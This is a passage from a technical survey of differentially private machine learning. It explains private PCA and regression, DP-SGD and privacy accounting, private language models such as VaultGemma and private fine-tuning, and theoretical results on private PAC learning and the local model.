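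It is easy to make a mistake when scaling the records. When *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) implements the noisy matrix for comparison, it divides every record by the length of the longest one. The guarantee does not cover this step because the divisor depends on the private data, which is also why noise scaled to local sensitivity fails. One unusually long record would shrink all the others until the noise hid them, so a clear result is evidence that nobody had such a record. A safe version fixes the maximum length in advance and shortens any record that exceeds it.

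Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed the exponential mechanism as an alternative, scoring each set of directions by how much of the variation it captures. They tested how well a linear classifier works on data reduced to the private components. The kddcup99 dataset has 494,021 network connections with 116 attributes, which they reduced to 4 dimensions. The localization dataset has 164,860 sensor readings from people doing various activities, with 44 attributes, which they reduced to 10. Their main experiments on these datasets use ε = 0.1, with δ = 0.01 for the noisy matrix, but they do not restate the values for the classifier test.

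| Components from | kddcup99 accuracy | localization accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis, no privacy | 98.97% | 100% |
| Exponential mechanism | 98.95% | 100% |
| Noisy matrix | 98.18% | 97.06% |
| Random directions | 98.23% | 96.28% |

The exponential mechanism matches the non-private result, but the test is easy. On kddcup99, random directions chosen without looking at the data lose less than one percentage point. The noisy matrix does no better than random there, even with a δ of 0.01, which is far too large for half a million records. This result reflects the noise formula more than the method, because for 116 attributes at these settings the formula adds several hundred times as much noise as the matrix needs.

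The exponential mechanism's distribution is also hard to sample from exactly, so Chaudhuri and colleagues approximated it by running a random process for 20,000 steps. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee privacy for this implementation. According to *Smooth Sensitivity Based Approach for Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2017), the only sampling method with a theoretical analysis takes time proportional to d⁶, where d is the number of attributes. For 100 attributes, that is a trillion steps before any constant factor.

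The noisy matrix remains the standard baseline, and recent methods are designed to improve on it when the data are favourable. The method of Le and colleagues starts with the directions computed from the noisy matrix and repeatedly refines them. Each step multiplies the current directions by the true matrix and adds noise. The product is again a sum over people. When no single record lines up closely with the main directions, each person's contribution to that sum is small, so the curator can cap it at a low value and add less noise. The noisy matrix can still be better on data where a few records dominate.

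### Regression, naive Bayes and the summation form

In *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore* (2006), Cheng-Tao Chu and colleagues rewrote ten common learning algorithms, including linear regression, naive Bayes, k-means and principal components, as sums over the data. They did this for speed, since each processor can add up its own share of the records and one processor can combine the subtotals. A curator can use the same sums for privacy by adding noise to each total before the algorithm continues.

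Linear regression fits a straight line, for example to predict a patient's bill from their age. The slope is

(n·Σxy − Σx·Σy) / (n·Σx² − (Σx)²),

so the curator needs five noisy totals and a single round. With both variables scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the noise on each total has a standard deviation of about 9.4 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients with evenly spread ages and the true slope is 0.5. The noise then shifts the slope by about 0.014. If all the ages lie within a tenth of the range, the denominator is 100 times smaller, the noise in it is larger than its true value, and the published slope could be almost anything. The line is therefore useful only if the ages vary enough, as well as there being enough patients.

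Adding noise to these totals amounts to perturbing the objective, because the squared error that linear regression minimises is a polynomial whose coefficients are those totals. Jun Zhang and colleagues used this idea in their functional mechanism, and extended it to logistic regression by approximating the loss with a polynomial. Adding a penalty on large slopes, as the 2011 method does, makes the result more stable by keeping the denominator away from zero, but it also pulls the slope towards zero.

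Naive Bayes is simpler still. It estimates how common each symptom is among ill and healthy patients, then multiplies the probabilities for a new patient's symptoms as if they were independent within each group. This requires only one table of counts for each symptom, computed once. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a private version that adds Laplace noise to the parameters. With Gaussian noise and 20 symptoms, the standard deviation is about 19 on each count at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If 800 patients are ill and 320 of them have a fever, the estimated rate of 40% is off by about 2.4 percentage points. If only 50 are ill and 20 have a fever, the noise is about as large as the fever count. One bad estimate can then spoil the whole prediction, because naive Bayes multiplies it by all the others.

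## How are neural networks trained with differential privacy?

The methods in the previous section do not carry over directly to neural networks. Perturbing the objective works only for a loss with a single minimum, and no small table of totals contains all the information from the data needed to train a network. But each step of the usual training procedure uses the data only to compute an average, so a developer can train a network from averages alone.

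A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over N examples. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

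∇L(θ) = (1/N)·Σ ∇loss(θ, xᵢ).

Each step therefore requires one average per parameter, at a θ that depends on the earlier answers. *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala, 2015) used this to run the standard gradient methods using statistical queries.

The size of a gradient has no natural upper limit. Noise large enough to hide every possible record would make the result useless, as *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) points out. The developer therefore has to cap the size of each example's gradient before averaging.

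### One step of DP-SGD

The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch. Every example joins it independently with probability q, so batches have about B = qN examples.
2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
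3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a threshold C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by B and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Record the privacy cost of the step with an accountant.

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and is unchanged. Adding or removing one example now changes the sum by at most C, so step 4 is an ordinary Gaussian mechanism. Step 5 is post-processing, so developers can replace it with a more elaborate update rule such as Adam.

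Abadi and colleagues add noise at every training step. They rejected the seemingly simpler approach of training normally and adding noise once, to the finished parameters, because nobody has a tight description of how those parameters depend on any one example, and enough noise to cover the worst case would make the model useless. Adding noise at every step also means the guarantee holds even if the attacker sees every noisy update, not just the finished network, and even if the attacker supplied every training example except the one being protected.

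### Why random batches reduce the privacy loss

Suppose each batch includes Novak's record with probability p = 0.01. In 99 steps out of 100 the record plays no part, and the output has the same distribution as if it were not in the dataset. Let P be the probability that a step's output falls in some set S when the record is absent from the data, and suppose that the step is (ε, δ)-private for the batch it receives. With the record in the data, the probability is at most

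(1 − p)·P + p·(e^ε·P + δ) = (1 + p(e^ε − 1))·P + pδ.

The step therefore satisfies differential privacy for the whole dataset with ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = pδ, which is the formula in *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022). A similar argument covers the inequality with the datasets swapped. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by subsampling. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) uses a single method to derive it for several ways of drawing the sample.

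When each step samples a record with probability p = 0.01, a step with ε = 1 has an effective ε of only 0.017. A step with ε = 10 still has an effective ε of 5.4, because with so little noise, an output that used the record nearly reveals that it did. The benefit also depends on keeping the sampling secret, since an attacker who knows which steps used Novak's record can ignore the rest.

For Gaussian noise, *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) states that the privacy loss of a step falls with the square of the sampling rate p. This agrees with the formula, since ε falls roughly in proportion to p, and ρ, the measure of privacy loss in zero-concentrated differential privacy, scales with the square of ε.

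### A worked privacy budget

Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, which amounts to 100 passes over the data. Without sampling, a step costs ρ = 1/(2σ²) = 0.031. Sampling multiplies this by about q², or 0.0001, so 10,000 steps cost 0.031 in total. The conversion rule then gives

ε ≈ 0.031 + 2√(0.031 × 11.5) ≈ 1.2.

This is a shortcut, because the privacy loss of a sampled Gaussian step follows the rule for ρ only up to a certain order α. The accountant that Abadi and colleagues built, which is closely related to Rényi differential privacy, gives an ε of 1.26, while advanced composition gives 9.34 for the same training run.

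The rule for ρ also shows how much keeping the batches secret strengthens the privacy guarantee. If the developer published the batch schedule and each example appeared in 100 steps, the total ρ would be 100/32 and ε would be about 15. If every step used every example, ε would be above 400.

Training for longer increases ε fairly slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Taking four times as many steps raises ε from 1.26 to 2.55.

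### From 2013 to 2016

Oliver Williams and Frank McSherry studied gradient descent with noisy updates before Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013) published *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates*. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) used one random example per step and kept the choice secret, which let them run n² steps on n records. They worked on convex problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global one, and assumed a known limit on the length of every gradient.

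Abadi and colleagues applied the method to neural networks. They clipped gradients instead of assuming a limit on their size, and used large random batches to make training more stable. The new accountant kept the calculated privacy loss low enough to train for thousands of steps. On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, their network classified 90% of test images correctly at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 73% at ε = 8 and about 80% without privacy. The CIFAR-10 network started with layers trained on another set of photographs, CIFAR-100, which they treated as public. Many later researchers also pretrained on data they treated as public, and the practice became controversial.

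### What clipping, noise and large batches cost

Clipping biases the gradient. Suppose three examples have slopes of 1, 1 and −4 for some parameter, so their average is −0.67. With a threshold of 1, the −4 becomes −1 and the average becomes +0.33, so the update moves the parameter in the wrong direction. A higher threshold reduces the bias but proportionally increases the noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to the median length of the unclipped gradients. That median depends on the private data, so a careful developer would estimate it from public data or count the estimate against the privacy budget. Trial runs with different settings also use up the budget.

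The total noise grows with the size of the network because every parameter gets its own noise. For d parameters, the noise vector has a length of about σC√d, while one example still contributes at most C. With a billion parameters and σ = 0.61, the noise is about 19,000 times as long as the longest clipped gradient. The clipped gradients from a batch of 1,000 examples add up to far less than that, but those from a batch of half a million could exceed it. For convex problems, Bassily and colleagues proved in 2014 that the extra loss due to privacy must grow as √d in the worst case. The effect may be smaller for real networks. Abadi and colleagues found that widening the hidden layer did not lower accuracy on MNIST, and Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, argue that the useful part of the gradients lies mostly in a few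 directions.

The need for large batches is less obvious, since a larger batch also raises q and therefore the privacy loss. When σ is well above 1, the σ required for a given ε is proportional to B, so after the noise is divided by B, the averaged gradient is equally noisy at any batch size. At low σ, the required σ no longer shrinks in proportion to B. With the budget above and batches 100 times smaller, the proportional rule would allow σ = 0.04. But Novak's record still has a 63% chance of appearing in at least one of the 10,000 steps, and noise of 0.04 cannot hide a gradient of length 1. So σ has to remain a sizeable fraction of 1 however small the batch is, and dividing that noise by a small B leaves more of it in the averaged gradient.

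DP-SGD is also slow. Ordinary training computes only the total gradient of a batch, but clipping needs each example's own gradient. With a billion parameters at four bytes each, storing that gradient takes 4 gigabytes per example. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) puts the time for one pass over the data at 10 to 30 times that of ordinary training. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) narrows the gap by clipping each layer's gradient separately and computing everything in one pass. On four GPUs, it reached 90% of the ordinary training speed for Llama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters.

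### How little noise can be enough

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, turned the argument about small σ into a theorem. They consider a single pass over the data, in which each example appears in exactly one of M steps, and an attacker who sees every noisy update. The attacker looks for the update that leans furthest towards the target's gradient. Among M updates without that gradient, chance alone produces a lean of about σ√(2 ln M) times C. If this is less than C, the update that used the target stands out. To prevent this, the noise must satisfy

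σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M).

The noise threshold is 0.27 for a thousand steps and falls only to 0.19 for a million. With noise below the thousand-step threshold, the paper's formula implies that an attacker can identify at least 72% of members while wrongly flagging 28% of non-members. The same limit holds, up to constant factors, when examples join batches independently, as in DP-SGD's first step. In the paper's experiments, noise at the threshold reduced accuracy substantially.

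Meeting the noise threshold does not make training private, because several passes need more noise than one. Using less noise than the threshold is less alarming if the attacker sees only the finished model, which is the usual situation. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumption that the attacker sees every update, not to the algorithm itself. Nobody has yet shown in general how much extra noise this assumption requires for neural networks, so developers who want a proof of privacy have to add enough noise to protect against an attacker who sees every update.

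### Scaling laws for private language models

Developers of ordinary language models use fitted formulas called scaling laws to predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text and computation. McKenna, Huang and colleagues fitted such laws for DP-SGD in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). They trained versions of the language model BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. Their main variable is the noise-batch ratio σ/B, which is the noise left in the averaged gradient when C = 1. For any ε, number of people and amount of computation, a privacy accountant gives the ratio, and the fitted curves then give the expected loss.

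The best private models are much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations available for training, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Private training also uses more text per parameter. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, counting a token each time it is used, while the best private runs for ε between 1 and 10 used between 1,000 and 100,000. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection, the best settings were closer to those for ε = 1 than to those for ordinary training.

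Extra computation also eventually stops helping. With one text sequence from each of 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stopped improving at about 10²⁰ operations and a model size of 114 million parameters. Reducing it further requires more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take one billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

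### VaultGemma

Google then used an improved version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. When it came out, it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the run, which used the 13 trillion tokens that Google had prepared for an earlier model, Gemma 2. Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and σ = 0.614. The team cut the sequences to 1,024 tokens so that the available computing power could handle such large batches. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

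The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Some documents appear in the training mix up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a short document that appears seven times, the group rule gives only ε = 14 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. The guarantee does not meaningfully protect a person's address that appears on hundreds of web pages.

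In practice the protection looks better than that. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorised text, while every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on four standard tests. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

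| Model | ARC-E (easy science questions) | HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | SIQA (social situations) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.78 | 39.09 | 46.16 | 11.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.34 | 61.04 | 49.28 | 39.75 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.10 | 47.91 | – | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between their model and Gemma 3 may be due to Gemma 3's newer design and different training recipe rather than to privacy. The gap is widest on trivia, which requires remembering particular facts.

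### Private fine-tuning

Most developers avoid this drawback by starting with a model trained without differential privacy, usually on web text, and then training it further on their own sensitive data with DP-SGD. This is called private fine-tuning, and its guarantee covers only the sensitive data. The model has already learned general language patterns, so the noisy steps only have to adapt it to the new data.

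Developers can also add less noise in total during fine-tuning by training fewer parameters. LoRA, a popular technique, freezes the model and trains only small matrices added to it. To reduce the noise further, Zheng and colleagues use part of the privacy budget on a short run of ordinary DP-SGD and record how the parameters move. They then project each gradient onto the small subspace defined by the main directions of movement and add noise only there. They can instead find these directions from public or related data, which uses none of the budget. They report accuracy close to that of non-private fine-tuning.

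In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model, Mellum, for code completion. Mellum was made by JetBrains, a programming tools company, and they fine-tuned it on the company's internal code. They trained the non-private version on 8 million examples and the private version on 80,000, once each, because the privacy budget ran out. The first two rows below show how closely the model's code matched what the programmer had written, and the third shows grades given by another language model.

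| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Non-private fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of characters and words | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| Grade from a language model | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 |

The private model kept between 70% and 92% of the improvement. Private training also reduced the AUC of a membership inference attack from 0.901 to 0.606. The AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training example above a random example from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5.

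The formal guarantee is very weak. Its ε is about 30, so by the definition alone an attacker's odds could change by a factor of ten trillion. The noise multiplier was 0.27, below Ertan and van Dijk's threshold of 0.31 for a run of about 156 steps. The reassuring evidence therefore comes from the measured attack, which had no access to the model's weights. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the smaller training run, because the two models differ in both. The private model is a research prototype, and JetBrains has not deployed it.

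### Private training and false statements

Scores for overlap or fluency can hide a loss of factual accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI topics, most of which GPT-J could not have known about because its original training data ended in 2020. They asked the model to write an article for each of these titles and measured the share of its claims that the real article supported.

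| Model | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, the model's training loss went down, but it learned nothing measurable about the AI topics. The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 on AI articles is not statistically significant. Human annotators saw the same pattern. Among the better articles, they found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model trained at ε = 16.

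Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from one sequence, so a private model should learn fewer rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues found it more worrying that the private models generated false statements in place of the missing facts. They attribute this to the models spreading probability over more candidate words, including wrong ones. In a further test, private models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data, and under stricter privacy budgets they did not learn it even at the highest frequencies tested.

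VaultGemma also produced fewer supported claims than the non-private Gemma models, but private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's knowledge from pretraining. For a hospital that wants a model to write discharge summaries, this favours starting from a knowledgeable non-private model, which again raises the question of what data that model was trained on and whose it was.

### Is a model private if only its fine-tuning was?

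Public pretraining has produced most of the impressive accuracy figures in the field. Bao and Bindschaedler collected the best published results for image classification, including these:

| Test | Non-private pretraining data | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 8 | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1 | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | None | 8 | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | JFT-300M | 4 | 81.7% |

The models are more accurate at a smaller ε when they are pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million.

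In *Position* (2022), Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini object to calling models private when they have been pretrained on public web data. Text and pictures on the web include things that people never agreed to share so widely, and a model can memorise them before any noise is added. If developers advertise the model as private and it then reveals somebody's details, people may stop trusting differential privacy. They also doubt the benchmarks, because CIFAR-10 contains the kind of photographs common on the web, whereas medical records may have little in common with public data. Pretraining might therefore help much less where privacy matters most. The largest pretrained models also run only on other companies' servers, so using them can mean handing over the private data.

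Google's researchers partly agree. McKenna and colleagues note that web data often lacks explicit consent, and Sinha and colleagues warn that fine-tuning with differential privacy does not erase what a model has already memorised. They consider the risk greatest for open models, whose weights anyone can probe.

Differential privacy protects a particular dataset, so JetBrains' ε applies to its internal code regardless of what Mellum learned from public code beforehand. That ε would mean less if the internal code had also been in the pretraining data, which is why Ramesh and colleagues chose a model whose training data can be inspected. The dispute is over whether people in the pretraining data have any privacy left to protect once their information is online. If they do, only private pretraining covers them, with the accuracy loss seen in VaultGemma and a guarantee that protects sequences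 instead of people. A developer can at least avoid misleading anyone by naming the dataset that ε covers.

### Do the reported improvements hold up?

Researchers publish many refinements of DP-SGD, each reported as the most accurate so far. Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 of them, all for image classification. Their results were consistent with the published ones for all 11 in the original settings. On other datasets or network designs, only seven fully achieved the claimed improvement.

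The methods that disappointed often came from papers that reported a single run, tested few tasks, or did not check which of several changes had produced the gain. Single runs are especially risky here because the added noise makes accuracy vary more from run to run than in ordinary training, so a lucky run can be mistaken for an improvement. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend repeating each comparison several times and applying a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is large compared with its variation. This is slow when a pass over the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as usual.

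## What can be learned privately, and what lies beyond statistical queries?

Private k-means, private decision trees and DP-SGD all learn from noisy averages. Theorists have asked what a private algorithm could learn if it used the data in other ways. They usually study "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which a learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown rule from a known class. Whatever the distribution of examples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − β, find a rule with an error rate of at most α on new examples. The number of examples it uses may grow only polynomially with 1/α, log(1/β) and the number of attributes d.

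A private learner must also satisfy differential privacy on every dataset, even though it needs to be accurate only when some rule in the class fits the data.

### A private version of Occam's razor

In learning theory, "Occam's razor" is the result that a learner can simply pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on its examples. The rule will do almost as well on new examples if there are enough of them compared with the logarithm of the number of rules. In 2008 Kasiviswanathan and colleagues made this private by using the exponential mechanism to pick the rule, with a higher score for fewer mistakes. The number of examples this learner needs is of order

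(ln|H| + ln(1/β)) · max{1/(εα), 1/α²},

where |H| is the number of rules.

Suppose a clinic records 100 yes-or-no symptoms for each patient and considers every rule of the form "ill if the patient has all the symptoms in this set". There are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules. By the standard inequalities, finding a rule within 10 percentage points of the best one with 95% probability takes about 14,600 patients without privacy and 17,600 with differential privacy at ε = 1.

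The drawback is computing time. A computer that scored a billion rules a second would need about 40 trillion years to score them all.

The result still shows that private learning needs only polynomially many examples in a very general case. If any learner, private or not, succeeds with polynomially many examples and writes down its rule in polynomially many bits, then it chooses from a set of rules whose size has a polynomial logarithm. The exponential mechanism can search the same set privately, so it also needs only polynomially many examples. The result left open which classes a private algorithm can learn quickly.

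### Parity functions

Any fast algorithm that uses only statistical queries has a fast private version. Parity functions are the standard example of something that such algorithms cannot learn. A parity function labels an example 1 if an odd number of attributes in a hidden set are "yes" and 0 otherwise, so changing any one of those attributes flips the label.

Suppose there are 100 attributes and every combination of values is equally likely. A learner could guess a set of attributes and ask how often its parity agrees with the label. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all possible examples, so the answer is 50% for every wrong guess. The learner therefore can't tell when a guess is wrong about only one attribute.

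Cleverer queries hardly help, because parity functions are all uncorrelated with each other and a single query cannot correlate strongly with many of them at once. For a query with values between 0 and 1, the squared correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1/4, so at most 1/(4τ²) of the correlations can exceed the tolerance τ. At τ = 0.01, that is 2,500 hidden sets out of 10³⁰. The same reply is within the tolerance for all the others, so each query rules out at most 2,500 sets. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues cite a 1994 theorem that even 2^(d/3) queries with a tolerance of 2^(−d/3) are not enough for d attributes. For 100 attributes, that is about ten billion queries, each accurate to about one part in ten billion.

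The problem is easy for a learner that sees the examples themselves. Let r_j be 1 if attribute j is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three attributes, and the examples (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have the labels 1, 1 and 0:

r₁ + r₂ = 1, r₂ + r₃ = 1, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the last cancels r₁ and r₂ and leaves r₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives r₂ = 0, and the first gives r₁ = 1, so the hidden set is attributes 1 and 3. This procedure is Gaussian elimination. With 100 attributes, 110 random examples determine the hidden set more than 99.9% of the time.

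### Making Gaussian elimination private

Ordinary Gaussian elimination is not private. If one person's record contradicts the others, the equations have no solution and the learner fails, so anyone who sees it succeed knows that no such record was in the data. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues avoid this as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, output "fail" and stop.
2. Otherwise, keep each example with probability p = ε/4 and discard the rest.
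3. Use Gaussian elimination to find all the solutions that fit the examples kept.
4. Publish one of these solutions at random, or output "fail" if there are none.

The privacy proof relies on the fact that adding one of these equations, if it does not contradict the others, either leaves the set of solutions unchanged or halves it. If the learner keeps Novak's record, the probability of publishing any particular solution can therefore at most double. Because the learner keeps the record only with probability p, its presence in the data multiplies the probability of publishing that solution by at most 1 + 2p/(1 − p). For ε up to 1/2, this factor is less than 1 + ε, which is less than e^ε.

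If Novak's record contradicts the others, no solutions remain and the learner has to output "fail". The learner starts by failing on purpose so that it outputs "fail" at least half of the time on any dataset. The probability of "fail" therefore cannot grow by more than the same factor.

For 100 attributes, an error rate of 10% and ε = 0.5, the proof requires about 11,300 examples and guarantees a success rate of at least one in four. To raise that rate, the learner repeats the procedure on separate batches of people, then chooses among the results by their error rates on one more batch, with Laplace noise added. No person is in more than one batch, so the repetitions use no more of the privacy budget. The full procedure takes about as much computing time as the ordinary method but needs roughly log(1/β)/ε times as many examples.

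Researchers have since adapted Gaussian elimination to a related requirement, replicability, under which repeating a study on a fresh sample should almost always produce the same rule. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives a polynomial-time replicable learner for parities.

### Private learning and noise-tolerant learning

A private learner must behave almost the same when one record changes, whereas a noise-tolerant learner must still find a good rule when a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong. Before the parity result, private learning looked much like learning from noisy data because statistical queries can be used for both.

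The private parity learner meets only the first requirement. If 5% of the 11,300 labels were wrong, about 70 of the roughly 1,400 examples it keeps would have wrong labels. The equations would almost certainly contradict each other, and the learner would output "fail", which still protects everyone's privacy but means it has learned nothing.

Ignoring the contradictions does not help, because Gaussian elimination adds equations together and their errors accumulate. If each label is wrong 5% of the time, the sum of 50 labels is wrong 49.7% of the time, which is barely better than a coin flip.

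Finding the hidden set despite such errors is called learning parity with noise. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists. An algorithm that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003 takes time 2^(O(d/log d)), only slightly better than exponential. If the assumption is true, private algorithms can learn parity quickly but noise-tolerant ones cannot.

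Reyzin points out that noise-tolerant learning also goes beyond statistical queries. If the hidden set lies within the first log d · log log d attributes, the 2003 algorithm runs in polynomial time, but statistical-query learners still need more than polynomially many queries.

### What the local model can learn

In the local model, people randomise their own data. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that an algorithm in this model can learn a class of rules if and only if a statistical-query algorithm can.

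To run a statistical-query algorithm in the local model, the organiser assigns a new group of people to each query q. Each person computes q on their own record, adds Laplace noise and reports the result, and the organiser averages the reports. In the earlier example of a clinic that looks for the best of 100 symptoms with τ = 0.05, each query takes about 10,900 people at ε = 1, or 1.1 million for all 100 queries. A trusted curator who uses Laplace noise needs 23,000 people for all 100.

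The other direction is more surprising, because local algorithms can be very complicated. A statistical-query algorithm never sees anybody's reply, so it has to make up replies that occur with the right frequencies. Take Warner's survey, in which people tell the truth two times out of three, and suppose that the true answer is yes for 20% of them. Then 40% of real replies are yes. The simulation produces each reply like this:

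1. Invent a person whose true answer is no, and randomise that answer. The result is yes a third of the time.
2. Use a statistical query to estimate how often real people give this reply. The query is valid because each person's chance of giving the reply is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that person's record.
3. Accept the reply with probability (real frequency)/(e^ε × invented frequency). Otherwise start again.

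Here e^ε is 2. The simulation accepts a yes with probability 0.4/(2 × 1/3) = 0.6, and a no with probability 0.6/(2 × 2/3) = 0.45. In each round it therefore outputs yes with probability 0.2 and no with probability 0.3, so 40% of its outputs are yes, as in the real survey.

The method works because differential privacy keeps the real frequency within a factor of e^ε of the invented one. The acceptance probability is therefore never above 1, and a reply takes e^ε rounds on average, or 2.7 rounds at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. The queries also have to be more precise by a factor of e^(2ε), so the equivalence means much less for local systems with a large ε.

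Since statistical queries cannot learn parity, a local algorithm would need data from a number of people that grows exponentially with the number of attributes to learn it. The proof of this gap between the local and central models needs no cryptographic assumption.

*Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025) puts statistical query learning and locally private learning into one framework. It treats the inexact answers to statistical queries as chosen by an opponent with limited power, and local privacy as a limit on what the learner observes. The same measure of difficulty then gives upper and lower bounds for both.

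### What a second round adds

In the local model, an algorithm that bases later queries on earlier answers, such as k-means, must query participants again after receiving their first responses. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed a class, masked parity, to show that this second round can be necessary.

In masked parity, each example has d yes-or-no attributes, a number i from 1 to d and a switch. If the switch is on, the label shows whether attribute i is in a hidden set. If it is off, the label is the parity of the attributes in that set, and a secret bit determines whether all these parity labels are reversed.

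A learner can learn the class in two rounds. In the first, it uses the examples with the switch on to query each attribute, which reveals the hidden set. In the second, it measures how often an example has the switch off and a label that disagrees with the parity computed from that set. The answer is 0 if the labels are not reversed and 1/2 if they are. With 128 attributes this takes 129 queries, and none needs a tolerance below 1/513.

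A learner with one round has to write its query about the secret bit before it knows the hidden set, which could be any of 2¹²⁸ sets. Even with a billion queries, about half of the time it mislabels at least a quarter of the examples. It can reach an error rate of exactly a quarter by learning the hidden set and guessing whenever the switch is off, so it needs a second round only to do better than that.

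Masked parity is an artificial problem, but Chen and Rakhlin note that interaction also reduces the data needed for some ordinary statistical problems under local privacy, such as certain hypothesis tests. Many organisations cannot use interaction because contacting people for a second round is expensive or impossible.

### Rules that are easy to learn but not privately

Statistical queries and Gaussian elimination are essentially the only known methods for fast PAC learning, and both have private versions. In 2008 Kasiviswanathan and colleagues therefore asked whether every class with a fast learner also has a fast private learner. In *Order-Revealing Encryption and the Hardness of Private Learning*, Bun and Zhandry (2015) showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, some classes do not.

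A threshold rule labels every number up to some unknown limit "yes" and every larger number "no". A simple learner outputs the largest number labeled "yes" in its sample. With 59 examples, its error rate is at most 5% with probability at least 95%, however many possible numbers there are. The learner is not private, because its output is somebody's record.

This learner never uses the numbers themselves, only their order. Bun and Zhandry therefore encrypted the numbers with order-revealing encryption, which lets anyone see which of two encrypted numbers is larger but nothing else. The simple learner still works, but a fast private learner cannot exist. Bun, Cohen and Desai (2024), in *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning*, give a short version of the proof:

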